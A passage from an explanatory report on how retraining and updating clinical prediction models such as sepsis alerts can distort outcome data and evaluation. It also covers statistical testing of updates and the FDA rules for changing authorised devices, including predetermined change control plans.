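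3. The hospital's records now contain 100 patients with these signs and only 21 cases of shock.
4. The hospital retrains the model on these records, and the new version gives the same signs a 21% risk.

If the alert threshold is 25%, the next 100 patients with these signs set off no alert, and 30 of them go into shock.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may look the least accurate. This hospital's scores show a predicted risk of 30% and an observed rate of 21%, and a model that overestimates risk could produce the same gap. Recalibration has the same problem as retraining. An intercept update would lower every patient's score, including those of the 900 patients who set off no alert and got no extra treatment.

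If the hospital retrains every year on only the latest records, the score for these signs will alternate between 30% and 21%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proved that scores can swing between two values in this way when treatment depends strongly on the score. When the dependence is weaker, the scores settle. Suppose doctors ignore the threshold and respond in proportion, so that a score of 30% leads them to prevent 30% of cases. Each new score is then 0.30 × (1 − the previous score), which gives 30%, 21%, 23.7%, 22.9% and eventually about 23.1%.

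At that point the model correctly predicts what happens to patients whose doctors have seen its score. But a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment, which is still 30%. The original model in the example lost its calibration because it helped nine patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes the related point that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is not useful for treatment decisions.

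### Simulations of retraining

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, measured this effect using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They split the Boston data into ten periods and trained a model on the first to predict death. To imitate successful alerts in the next period, they changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records, reset its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and repeated the process.

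In the worst case, when alerts prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 44% to 27%. The model would have raised false alarms for 73 of every 100 survivors, up from 56. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), the published version of the study, reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% in relative terms after one retraining.

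In a second scenario, the New York hospitals used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Preventing these injuries also prevented some deaths, which affected a separate model that the researchers later trained to predict death. The table shows the specificity of the death models in both scenarios, with the retraining figures averaged over all rounds.

| Share of correct alerts that prevented the outcome | None | 5% | 50% |
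|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, retrained repeatedly | 60% | 48% | 41% |
| New death model, after use of the kidney model | 63% | 58% | 54% |

In a third scenario, the hospitals used both models at once, and treating a patient in response to one model's alert could make the other model's prediction out of date. When staff acted on 75% of alerts, the share of predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death.

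A 5% success rate is plausible for a sepsis alert. In the first Michigan test of Epic's model, that rate would have meant preventing the outcome in about 42 stays, far fewer than the 183 in which an alert might have sped up treatment. But the simulated losses also reflect staff neglecting patients with low scores, which Vaid and colleagues represented by changing the outcome for 1% of patients whom the model had correctly rated as low risk. In a unit where 10% of patients die, this alters nearly as many records as preventing 5% of the predicted deaths. It also adds deaths among patients who look healthy, and these deaths are hard to predict without many false alarms. The team says retraining does harm even with little or no neglect, but the figures above combine both effects.

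### Why monitoring gives the wrong answer

Such problems are difficult for a hospital to detect by monitoring the model. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed while doctors increasingly treated the patients it flagged. When the share of patients receiving treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and the measured positive predictive value by about 65%.

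Suppose ten of the 900 unflagged patients in the septic shock example also go into shock. Without treatment, the model would have caught 30 of 40 cases, a sensitivity of 75%, with a PPV of 30%. With treatment, the records show 21 of 31 cases, so the sensitivity appears to be 68% and the PPV 21%. A safety committee could easily respond by retraining or switching off a model that was working.

Tracking patients' overall health instead of the model's accuracy can also mislead. Ansari and colleagues point out that deaths may stay level despite an accurate alert, because doctors distrust it or have no effective treatment, and may fall because of the season. This weakens the case for any rule that allows updates as long as someone monitors performance. Liley and colleagues called a 2019 FDA proposal of this kind "potentially seriously flawed".

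### Alerts that create their own evidence

An alert can also make a model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 definition requires worsening organ function as well as signs of suspected infection, which include the cultures and antibiotics that an alert can prompt. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, of whom 15 would have met the definition anyway. It prompts cultures and antibiotics for 20 more, eight of whom have worsening organ function for another reason, such as heart disease. The hospital now records 23 cases of sepsis instead of 15, so the PPV rises from 15% to 23%, even though none of the extra eight patients has an infection. Retraining then raises the risk score for patients like them.

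*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites research by Adam and colleagues, who found that a model's false-positive rate rises when people rely too much on its predictions and later retrain it on the resulting data.

The steady sepsis rates at the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study are some evidence that the new alerts changed few labels, but the earlier rates also came from hospitals with live alerts. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If alerts prevented eight cases and created eight false ones, the rate would stay the same, but the records would misrepresent 16 patients.

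Decisions to withhold treatment can do more harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the transplant patients don't get it and die. After retraining, the model puts such patients' chance of survival at zero. Its predictions look accurate, and nobody learns whether ECMO would have saved some of these patients.

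### Local habits and small groups

Even without an alert, records depend on how a hospital codes and tests. If staff start coding sepsis more thoroughly for billing, a model trained on billing codes will predict more sepsis in the same kinds of patients. Unequal testing can cause a more serious problem. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 40 people with sepsis, but doctors order cultures and antibiotics for 36 of them in one group and 24 in the other. The recorded rates are 3.6% and 2.4%. A model trained on these records will tend to give the second group lower scores, so its members will set off fewer alerts and may get even fewer tests. The model would still appear well calibrated for both groups when checked against the same records.

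In Wong and colleagues' data, the recorded sepsis rate was 1.6 to 2.2 times as high for White patients as for Black patients at each of the four health systems. Differences in age or reasons for hospital visits might explain the whole gap. But unequal testing could have contributed, because the Sepsis-3 definition misses untreated patients.

Wong and colleagues also compared the retrained model's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy closely followed each group's sepsis rate, with no group far from that pattern. The comparison covers only the retrained model, so it does not show whether retraining helped or harmed any group.

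An overall average could easily hide such harm. At MetroHealth, 30 of the 1,850 encounters with sepsis involved Asian patients. If an update missed six more of these, sensitivity for Asian patients would fall by 20 percentage points, but overall sensitivity would fall by only 0.3 points. A one-point improvement among everyone else would more than offset that overall drop. A hospital therefore needs to compare the old and new versions within each group, although with 30 cases a difference of six could be due to chance.

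### Staff who know the old version

An update can also disrupt the work of people who have learned when to trust the old model. Suppose the old version is wrong about 15 patients in every 100, and 12 of those are on dialysis. An experienced nurse knows this, so she examines dialysis patients herself and corrects 10 of the 12 errors, leaving five errors in total.

The new version is wrong about only ten patients. Two are on dialysis, and the nurse corrects both errors. The other eight take drugs that slow the heart, and the old version was right about all of them. The nurse has no reason to doubt their scores, so she doesn't correct these errors. Although the model has improved, the nurse and the model together make more mistakes than before.

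Engineers call an update backward compatible if it stays right where the old version was right. Here the new version is right in 77 of the 85 cases the old version got right, or about 91%. A hospital can calculate this figure by running both versions on the same patients. It can also warn staff about the kinds of patients for whom the new version makes new errors, which AUROC alone would not identify.

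Frequent retraining makes it harder for staff to learn a model's weaknesses. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, sensitivity and specificity on new patients fluctuated widely from one update to the next, even though the team reset the threshold each time. Liley and colleagues argue that people will generally trust a model more if its predictions seem stable. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems that changed the model behind their sepsis alerts and kept the rest of the workflow the same, but the researchers did not measure whether staff made better decisions afterward.

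### Remedies and their costs

A hospital can run a new model silently before using it, as Mass General Brigham did, so that its scores cannot influence treatment or testing. *Before Sepsis Strikes* notes that a silent phase also shows whether data arrive on time and how many alerts staff would face. But it delays any benefit to patients, and the model can influence the data once it goes live. Older alerts can still affect the data during the silent phase, and hospitals may rely on them too heavily to switch them off. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) notes that pausing a program can also be difficult because a hospital with a dedicated team may have to furlough its members or find them other work.

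Withholding alerts from a random sample of patients gives cleaner evidence while the model is in use. In the septic shock example, withholding them from 100 flagged patients would reveal the true 30% risk, but nine patients would develop shock that the alert would have prevented. Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding alerts becomes harder to defend once they are part of standard care. The sample may also need to be large. By Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula, a hospital would need about 180 patients in each group for a roughly even chance of detecting a fall in risk from 30% to 21%, and about 16,000 in each for the same chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 29%. Chen and colleagues get more information from such trials by reweighting the treated patients to resemble untreated ones. In their tests, this identified the better of two models more reliably than using untreated patients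 alone.

Another approach is to account for treatment in the model, but simply adding it as an input can backfire. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk. Vaid and colleagues tried adding an input that showed whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction. The retrained models relied too heavily on this input and did worse on new patients.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how much the alert has changed the outcome rate, and use that to correct the measured accuracy:

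True PPV = observed PPV − (change in outcome rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, shock fell by nine cases per 1,000 patients, or 0.9 percentage points, and the alert flagged 10% of patients. The true PPV is therefore 21% + 0.9%/0.10 = 30%. This drop in shock is hard to estimate. If the share of patients treated rose from 5% to 11%, and treatment lowered each patient's risk by 15 percentage points, the drop would be 6% × 15 points = 0.9 points. But the hospital has to know the effect of treatment, which it can estimate from ordinary records only if they include every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others, and no test can confirm that they do. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

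Treatment cannot change some outcomes, so feedback does not distort them. Chen and colleagues used a dataset in which laboratories had tested bacteria from urine infections against several antibiotics, so the results did not depend on which drug the doctor prescribed. Few sepsis outcomes are independent of treatment. Ansari and colleagues identify one measure that stays reliable, which is the share of unflagged patients who avoid the outcome. If the model influences care only through alerts, it has no effect on these patients. A hospital can check this share with little effort, but it does not measure false alarms.

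Doctors can also read patients' charts and decide who had sepsis. Researchers judge automated definitions against this kind of review, and it could remove the eight false cases in the earlier example. But reviewing the 7,401 septic encounters in Wong and colleagues' study would take over 1,200 hours at ten minutes each, and finding untreated cases would mean reading other charts too. Even a careful reviewer usually cannot tell whether a patient who recovered would have gone into shock without the alert.

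Several of these methods work better if the hospital knows which patients' care was affected by predictions. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking those patients. Without such a log, a hospital that wants to exclude them from its retraining data has to exclude everyone the alert flagged, which in the septic shock example would remove 21 of the 31 recorded cases.

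## How much testing shows that a changed model is no worse?

Suppose the invented hospital has retrained its sepsis alert on records it trusts. It tests the old version on 50 septic patients and the new one on another 50. The old version catches 40 (80%) and the new one 35 (70%). The difference is not statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.25), and the hospital's sepsis committee concludes that the new version is no worse.

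The data don't support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 27 percentage points to a gain of 7, so the update may have made the model much worse. The fewer patients the hospital tests, the more likely it is to get this falsely reassuring result.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The hospital first chooses a margin, the largest loss it will accept, and keeps the old version unless the data rule out a bigger loss. With a margin of five points, the lower end of the interval would have to be above −5, but here it is −27.

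Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both rules. They gave a new model a loss just over the limit (2.2 points, with 2.0 allowed) in one of 32 groups, and tested each group on 512 examples. The rule that accepted the model unless testing detected significant harm did so 99.7% of the time, while a non-inferiority test accepted it 2.6% of the time. With only one group, the first rule still accepted the model 92.7% of the time. It did worse with 32 groups because running many tests usually means requiring stronger evidence of harm from each, to avoid false alarms, and this makes real harm easier to miss.

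The non-inferiority test needs no such correction, because the new model has to pass in every group. But this requirement also makes good models fail more often. If a hospital checks five groups of patients and a good model has an 80% chance of passing in each, the model will pass in all five only about a third of the time.

### How many cases?

Suppose the new version's true sensitivity is 80% and the hospital wants to show that it is not below 75%. The hospital accepts a 2.5% risk of passing a model that catches only 75% of cases, and it wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of passing this one. The usual approximation for the number of septic patients is:

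n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 500

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the 2.5% risk and the 80% power. With 500 septic patients, one standard error is 1.8 points, so the hospital has to observe a sensitivity of at least 78.5% for the lower end of its interval to reach 75%. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% will manage that about four times in five. (A slightly stricter formula gives about 560 patients.)

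Where 3% of encounters involve sepsis, finding 500 cases requires about 17,000 encounters. A smaller margin quickly makes the test impractical, because the formula divides by the square of the margin. A margin of two points would require about 3,100 cases, or more than 100,000 encounters.

Mass General Brigham as a whole could easily test a five-point margin. It recorded 5,832 cases of sepsis between 17 March and 31 August 2024, or about 500 every two weeks. But its two critical access hospitals, which are small and rural, had only 102 of those cases in 11,215 encounters (0.9%), according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. At that rate, the two hospitals together would need about 55,000 encounters, or 27 months, to reach 500 cases, and one of them alone might need four or five years.

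With the hospitals' 102 sepsis cases, a model with a true sensitivity of 80% would have passed only about one time in four. False alarms are much easier to measure. The same hospitals had over 11,000 encounters without sepsis, enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within about 0.6 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the old version when the evidence is too weak. They tried their method on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with about 36 test images per digit. The method rejected every update, even in an experiment where the updates had raised average accuracy. Keeping the old version isn't always the safe choice for a hospital, as EuroSCORE's growing overestimates show.

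### Running both versions on the same patients

Testing two versions on separate patients is inefficient because chance differences between the patients obscure differences between the versions. With a five-point margin and a sensitivity of 80% for both versions, the hospital would need about 1,000 septic patients in each group.

If the hospital runs both versions on the same patients, as four health systems did with the two versions of Epic's model, the patients on whom they agree cancel out. Assuming the two versions are equally sensitive, the number of septic patients needed is:

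n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of septic patients on whom they disagree / margin²

The hospital needs about 310 septic patients if the versions disagree on 10% of them, and about 125 if they disagree on 4%. The two rural hospitals would then wait about 17 months in the first case and seven in the second, instead of 27. However, this test compares the new version only with the old one. If the old version was catching half of the cases at that hospital, the new one can pass by catching half as well.

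Pairing also reduces the number of diagnoses to judge, since reviewers can concentrate on patients for whom the versions disagree. In the example in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, they had to judge only 307 of 4,302 episodes. This gave an estimate of 87.5% for the updated model's specificity, close to the 88.9% from a separate validation but with a wider confidence interval.

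Testers sometimes don't need to check any diagnoses. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that if two versions of a model disagree on fewer than 1% of patients, their overall accuracy cannot differ by more than one percentage point. In tests on 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates passed on this basis alone. When the method needed diagnoses or other labels, it typically used 327, compared with 2,906 for checking every case.

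This shortcut is risky for a rare condition. If 3% of patients have sepsis and the versions disagree about 1% of all patients, that 1% could include a third of the septic ones. Sensitivity could then fall by 33 points while overall accuracy fell by only one. The hospital would therefore still have to review the charts on which the versions disagreed.

### Small losses add up

A margin that is reasonable for one update may be too wide for a series of them. If each version is allowed to be two percentage points worse than the last, five updates can lower sensitivity from 80% to 70%, even though every update passed its test. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". It can happen when they test each new drug against the previous one instead of the original.

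In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem in medical software. An update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity relative to the reference version and reduced neither by more than five points. In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The manufacturer alternated which measure got worse, so the model gradually declined on both. In another, the proposals improved at first and then alternately declined and recovered. The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved version.

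| Each update tested against | Gradual decline | Early gains, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| (No updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Testing against the original version prevents the slide, because the total permitted loss is one margin, however many updates there are. But it doesn't protect later improvements: if a model has gained ten points, an update that loses five of them is still better than the original. Testing against every approved version prevents both problems but slows progress. When every proposal was four points better than the version in use, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole simulation under this policy, compared with 77.1% when testing against the latest version.

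*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the policy's guarantees also assume that the patients stay much the same. But hospitals often update a model because their patients have changed. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which different versions were best at different times, the strictest policy averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

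When the patient population changes, it is also harder to tell whether an update helped. Suppose version 1 caught 80% of last year's cases and version 2 catches 83% of this year's. If version 1 would have caught 85% of this year's cases, the cases have become easier to detect and the update has made the model worse at detecting them. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA, 2026) proposes measuring separately the model's improvement on current data, the change due to the new data, and how well the model retains what it had learned before. A hospital can make such comparisons only if it keeps its old versions in working order.

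### Reusing the same test patients

If a hospital tests every update on the same cases, each result gives the developer some information about those patients. A developer who builds on the changes that passed and drops the ones that failed will gradually fit the model to the test. A hospital with few cases will be tempted to reuse them anyway.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who started with the best possible model, so any change would make it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and learned only whether each had passed. With an error rate of 10% per test, at least one bad change passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the AUROC appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by an average of 0.025.

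The standard protection is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate among all possible tests. Because the developer can respond to each result, 15 updates could lead to 32,767 different tests. If the total error rate is 10%, each test is allowed an error rate of about three in a million, and few good updates can pass a test that strict.

Feng and colleagues found less wasteful methods. When an update passes, its share of the permitted error can go to later tests. The developer can also commit in advance to a plan for producing updates, which makes the tests less strict as long as the updates stay close to the plan. In a simulation of 15 mostly beneficial updates, the plain correction approved an average of two, and the best new method approved an average of 5.5. Other researchers add random noise to the test results, but this usually requires far more data than a hospital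 has.

A simpler solution is to choose the update on one set of patients and test it once on another. When Zhang and colleagues simulated testing 100 harmful candidates without correcting for multiple tests, at least one passed and was released 97.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate beforehand on separate data also kept the error rate close to its 5% target.

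*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often developers would be misled if they picked the best of several changes and judged it on the same data they used to pick it. In five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the changes that seemed to help did not improve results on data held out from the start. The share was 38% to 64% when the apparent gain was half a point or less, and at most 4% when it was more than two points.

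Sunaryono's remedy needs no extra data. It divides the available records into three parts, chooses a change using two, tests it on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts the change only if the lower confidence limit for the gain exceeds a set margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less in every collection.

### Testing while the model is in use

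A hospital that must wait 17 months for enough cases will want to check the results sooner. With an ordinary test, checking every month and stopping at the first pass makes a bad model more likely to pass. Sequential methods solve this with wider confidence intervals. The probability that all the intervals contain the true value is at least 95%, no matter how often the hospital checks.

Balachandran tested such a method on more than 14,000 replayed streams of data. In the main tests, the intervals missed the true value only 0.02% of the time, with no false alarms. But when the data changed in sudden bursts, the intervals missed about 16% of the time. Starting afresh on recent data reduced this to 6.5%. The guarantee also fails if staff choose which charts to review because the outcome looked bad, for example after a complaint. Many hospitals find problems this way.

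*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that hospitals should use tests with known error rates to detect both changes in patient data and drops in model performance. Many hospitals now rely on manual checks and broad averages.

An updating method can also be guaranteed in advance, without testing each version. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) adjust a model's scores each time they learn a patient's outcome. The correction starts close to the original model and moves further away only as evidence accumulates. They prove that, however the patients change, the average error in predicted risk over the whole period will exceed the original model's by no more than a chosen margin. In their main examples, the margin is 5% of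 the original model's initial error.

They tried the method on past admissions to a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicts a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Diagnoses had become less common, so the original model's predictions were too high. Continual recalibration reduced an index of calibration error from 1.53 to 0.69, and a version designed for changing conditions reduced it to 0.45. The AUROC hardly changed, as one would expect from recalibration.

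This guarantee covers only average performance. The adjusted model may do worse than the original for a time. It may also do worse for one group of patients, unless the hospital runs a separate correction for each group. The method also needs unbiased outcomes, and an alert that changes treatment may bias them. The guarantee weakens as the number of adjustable parameters grows, so the method works better for a two-parameter correction than for full retraining.

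### Can small hospitals pool their evidence?

Small hospitals could pool evidence about a shared retraining procedure instead of each proving that its own model is safe. Suppose 100 hospitals retrain a model in the same way, and each tests the original and retrained versions on 50 septic patients. If the versions disagree on 10% of these patients, each hospital can measure its own change in sensitivity only to within about nine points, but together they can measure the average change to within about 0.9 points.

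But an average can hide harm at individual hospitals, as it can for groups of patients. If ten of 100 hospitals lost nine points and the other 90 gained one, the average change would be zero. A hospital deciding whether to use the procedure needs to know how often the procedure does harm. If researchers checked 60 hospitals thoroughly and found no harm at any, they could be 95% confident that the procedure harms fewer than 5% of similar hospitals.

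Small hospitals have too few cases for a thorough check, but Sunaryono's experiments suggest a way to use data from larger ones. The procedure was given at most 2,430 records for each task, and its decisions were judged on records it had never seen. A sepsis vendor could similarly retrain its model on only as many of a large hospital's cases as a small hospital has, then use the rest of the large hospital's records to see whether the update helped. This would test the procedure with a small hospital's amount of data, though not necessarily under its other conditions.

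Sunaryono calculates, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5.5% of the changes the procedure accepts are false improvements. This limit extends to new sites only if the tested sites are independent and come from the same population as the new ones. Hospitals in one network often share laboratories, software and coding rules, so 60 of them may provide much less evidence than 60 independent hospitals. Sunaryono's 12 clinical tasks came from only six sources, and the reduction in false improvements was statistically clear across the tasks but not across the sources.

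Small rural hospitals may also differ from the large ones that supply the evidence. The evidence applies only to hospitals that follow the procedure the researchers tested, including the same definition of sepsis and the same rule for accepting an update. If a hospital maps its lactate results to the wrong field, other hospitals' success doesn't show that its updated model is safe. The FDA already reviews procedures to some extent, because a predetermined change control plan describes how the manufacturer will develop and validate each planned change.

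Pooled evidence cannot rule out that a particular hospital is an exception, but a small local test can detect a large failure. Suppose a hospital switches the new version off if it catches fewer than 18 of the first 30 septic patients. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail this test only about three times in 1,000, while one whose sensitivity had fallen to 50% would fail 82% of the time. The two rural hospitals together would see 30 cases in about seven weeks. The test would detect a fall to 70% only about 8% of the time, so the hospitals would still depend on the pooled evidence for losses of that size.

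## When can an FDA-authorised device be changed for one site without a new review?

A vendor can retrain an authorised sepsis alert for one hospital without a new FDA review if the change is minor enough or follows a plan that the agency reviewed in advance. Otherwise, it must ask the FDA to review the changed version.

### The ordinary rule

According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), more than 90% of AI-enabled devices reach the US market through a 510(k), an application in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. After clearance, the FDA requires a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in the device's intended use. The highest-risk devices go through premarket approval (PMA) instead.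 With some exceptions, their manufacturers need a supplement to the approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant.

The word "could" sets a low threshold for requiring a new application. Expecting a change to help does not exempt a vendor from applying, because an improvement also affects effectiveness. At the invented hospital, retraining on three years of local records would change which patients set off the alert, so the vendor would almost certainly need a new 510(k). Selling the alert for the labour ward, which its clearance does not cover, might well count as a major change in intended use. Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would meet neither test, so the vendor would only record the correction in its own files.

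This rule makes local versions expensive, because a vendor serving 100 hospitals might need 100 applications to give each one its own retrained model, and more whenever it retrained them.

### A plan reviewed in advance

Congress created another route in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets the FDA approve or clear a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device. The manufacturer can then make any change consistent with the plan without filing a PMA supplement or a new 510(k). FDA slides describe the section as "self-executing", which means manufacturers could submit plans before the agency finished its guidance.

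The law requires every change under a plan to keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA can also set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to notify people if the changed device does not work as intended.

Section 515C also stops unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for other products. A company that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*). Without this rule, small losses could build up from one company's product to the next, as they can over a series of updates.

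The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In both versions, the FDA recommends a plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, and the criteria it must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

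The August 2025 version also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can take another approach that meets the legal requirements. But the FDA must authorise the plan together with the device. If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and seek authorisation for the device alone.

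### A plan for one hospital's sepsis alert

A plan should state whether each change will be the same on every device or differ between devices. For local adaptations, the FDA also wants to know which local conditions justify a change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether it will be automatic. A sepsis vendor might name a local sepsis rate outside the range in its original test, or a difference between predicted and observed risk that exceeds a set threshold. "To improve performance" would not be enough, because it applies to every hospital. Naming the conditions also identifies the hospitals that should keep the standard version, which matters because retraining a model that already works can make it worse.

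The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Examples include retraining on new data from the intended patients and adapting the software to new sources of the same input. At the invented hospital, a plan could probably cover new data mappings, recalibration, retraining and the new threshold that retraining requires. It could not cover a change of intended use, and the FDA believes that most changes to a device's stated indications would be hard to judge in advance.

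The protocol has four components, and the first is data management. The vendor has to explain how it will collect the hospital's records, keep the test patients separate from the training patients, and decide who really had sepsis. The FDA calls the method for deciding this the reference standard. If doctors will review charts, the agency suggests stating their number, their qualifications, and how they will settle doubtful cases. It also asks how a vendor that reuses test patients will avoid learning too much about them, the problem that Feng and colleagues simulated.

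The FDA generally asks for test data from other sites, which fits local changes poorly because a model retrained for one hospital needs to be tested on that hospital's patients. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and a sensible plan would test the model on later patients from the same hospital.

None of the FDA's sample questions is directly about alerts that change the outcomes in a hospital's records. The closest is whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the device's errors. For a live sepsis alert they may not be, because a false alert can lead to a false record of sepsis.

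The second component is retraining. The vendor states which parts of the model can change, what will trigger retraining, and how it will limit overfitting. The plan for a sepsis model might allow new weights but no new inputs, with retraining to start once the hospital has recorded a set number of new cases.

For the third component, performance evaluation, the vendor chooses its measures, statistical tests and pass marks before it sees any results. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Using both comparisons combines two of the policies that Feng and colleagues studied, so it limits the total loss in performance while protecting some later gains.

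If a change fails its test and the vendor cannot resolve the failure, the vendor must record it and abandon the change. The vendor can repeat the test if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan. Repeating the test is reasonable when, say, a data file was corrupt, but a vendor that looks hard enough for such causes gives a bad model extra chances to pass by luck.

The pass marks also determine which hospitals can have a local version. With a five-point margin, the two rural Mass General Brigham hospitals might need about 17 months to see enough septic patients. A vendor could be allowed to adapt its alert for small hospitals but never collect enough evidence to do so.

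In the last component, the vendor describes how it will install the updated version, tell users about differences in performance, and monitor the results. The FDA says the labelling should reflect the version available to the user, including any changes specific to the site. It also asks whether the vendor could restore the previous version if something went wrong.

### Ventilators and patient monitors

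The FDA's December 2024 text includes an invented example of local adaptation, in which software recommends ventilator settings that a clinician enters into the machine. Its authorised plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for particular sites without a new submission, to improve recommendations for patients with a condition on which there was previously too little data. Under the plan, the manufacturer collects new data, retrains the model, and checks it against patient outcomes and adverse events using the criteria in the protocol. It then installs the new version only at the relevant sites and updates the labelling to explain how the model accounts for local experience and prevalence.

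In the second version of the scenario, the manufacturer makes the same planned change but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The change then needs a new submission, even though the plan lists it.

The sepsis studies show why this strictness makes sense. The AUROC of Mass General Brigham's model depended heavily on the definition of sepsis, so if a plan required at least 0.87, the vendor could make the same model pass or fail by choosing the definition. A vendor that planned to have doctors review charts to identify sepsis therefore could not switch to billing codes, even if one hospital had no doctors available. If it switched and released the update anyway, the device would generally become "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order.

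Another example is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the original catches 80% of cases and the margin is five points, no later version may fall below 75%, however many updates the manufacturer makes. If retraining produces a model that can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer must make a new submission before advertising this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

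The FDA describes a comparison with the original device, but in the worked result the manufacturer compares the new sensitivity with a baseline percentage. This ambiguity matters for local changes because the two comparisons could give opposite answers for the same hospital. The table shows two invented hospitals, with a five-point margin and no allowance for chance.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
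|---|---|---|
| Original version, central test | 80% | 80% |
| Original version, this hospital | 60% | 90% |
| Retrained version, this hospital | 70% | 78% |
| Compared with the central figure | Fails | Passes |
| Compared with the original on local patients | Passes | Fails |

Using the central figure would deny Hospital A an improvement and let Hospital B install a version that misses more than twice as many cases. A plan for local adaptation should therefore require the vendor to run both versions on the hospital's own patients. The plan may also need to set a minimum sensitivity, since 70% could still be too low for safe use.

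### A real update: Fibresolve

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

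Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath). The software combines the two networks' results, but uses only version 1 if the extra information is missing.

The team tested both versions on scans from the same 300 patients at two US centres. These scans had also supplied the evidence for the original authorisation. None of the patients' data had been used for training. The plan had set a non-inferiority margin of ten percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

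| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
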